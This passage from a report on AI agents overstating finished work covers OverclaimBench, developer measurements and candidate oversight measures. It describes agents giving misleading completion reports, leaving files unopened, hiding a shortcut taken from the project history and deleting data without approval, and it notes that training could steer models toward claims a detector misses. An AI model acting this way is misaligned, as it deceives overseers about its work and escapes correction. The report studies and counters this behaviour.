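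Yang and colleagues suggest scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator would write three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate, and one so hedged that it hides real progress. All three should earn the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should earn full credit for reporting. The hedged version is needed because agents rewarded only for avoiding false claims would learn to claim very little.

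Using FaithDetector to supply that reward would be risky because it misses about 13% of unfaithful claims, and training could push a model towards the kinds of claims the detector misses.

### What developers measure themselves

Developers now publish some measurements of false completion claims, and these are more encouraging than OverclaimBench's results. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with older models, had GPT-5.6 Sol write new replies at the same points, and used an AI judge to label them. Based on these labels, OpenAI predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

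The simulation's estimate of a rate is typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is more than the factor of 1.4 that a 30% fall represents. Comparing two simulations should cancel part of that error, but the estimated fall is still rough. It also applies to ChatGPT conversations, which are seldom as long as a review of 240 proofs. For coding work, OpenAI lists overclaiming among the mostly low-severity faults, and its main comparison covers only more serious ones, such as deleting data without approval. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, but this does not mean that false reports halved.

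Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. According to Digital Applied's commentary on the previous version's card, *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), that version gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, 40% of all Claude Fable 5 runs ended in a misleading report.

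Both figures can be right, because they come from different tasks. Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with looser safeguards, would cut corners on questions that required tracing code through several files, and it missed only one. Fable 5 left files unopened in more than half of its OverclaimBench runs. A good score on short tests is evidently a poor predictor of performance on long, tedious ones.

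Monitoring can also reveal omissions that a standard test might not cover. Anthropic describes a case in which a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history and used it. Nothing in the task forbade this, but the agent did not mention it in its final report.

### Ranking the measures

None of these studies measured whether overseers made better decisions, so the ranking reflects how well each requirement or check has worked in tests on agents' reports or records, with the best-supported first.

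| Measure | Evidence so far | Experiment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software lists the files an agent never opened | Used on all 1,140 OverclaimBench runs; does not test whether the work is right | Give the list to half of a group of reviewers and count the defects each half catches |
| AI checker with access to the record | FaithDetector and Sauron both beat simpler judges | An outside team tests them on new agents and private projects, and measures users' decisions |
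| Training that rewards honest admissions | Developers report fewer false claims, but misleading reports remain common on long tasks | Train two copies of a model, one with the reward, and test both on long but feasible tasks |
| Reports that carry their evidence | Indirect, from AI readers | Randomly assign developers to plain or evidence-carrying reports on sound and faulty work |
| Claim-to-evidence graphs | Two case studies | Compare reviewers who use the graph with reviewers who use the ordinary log |
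| General request to describe the scope | Most incomplete runs still misled, with no comparison group | Randomly vary the prompt between no request, a general one and a demand for a list of unread files |

The prompt experiment would be the easiest to run. It needs no human participants, and Smyth and colleagues already have the tasks and the scoring software.
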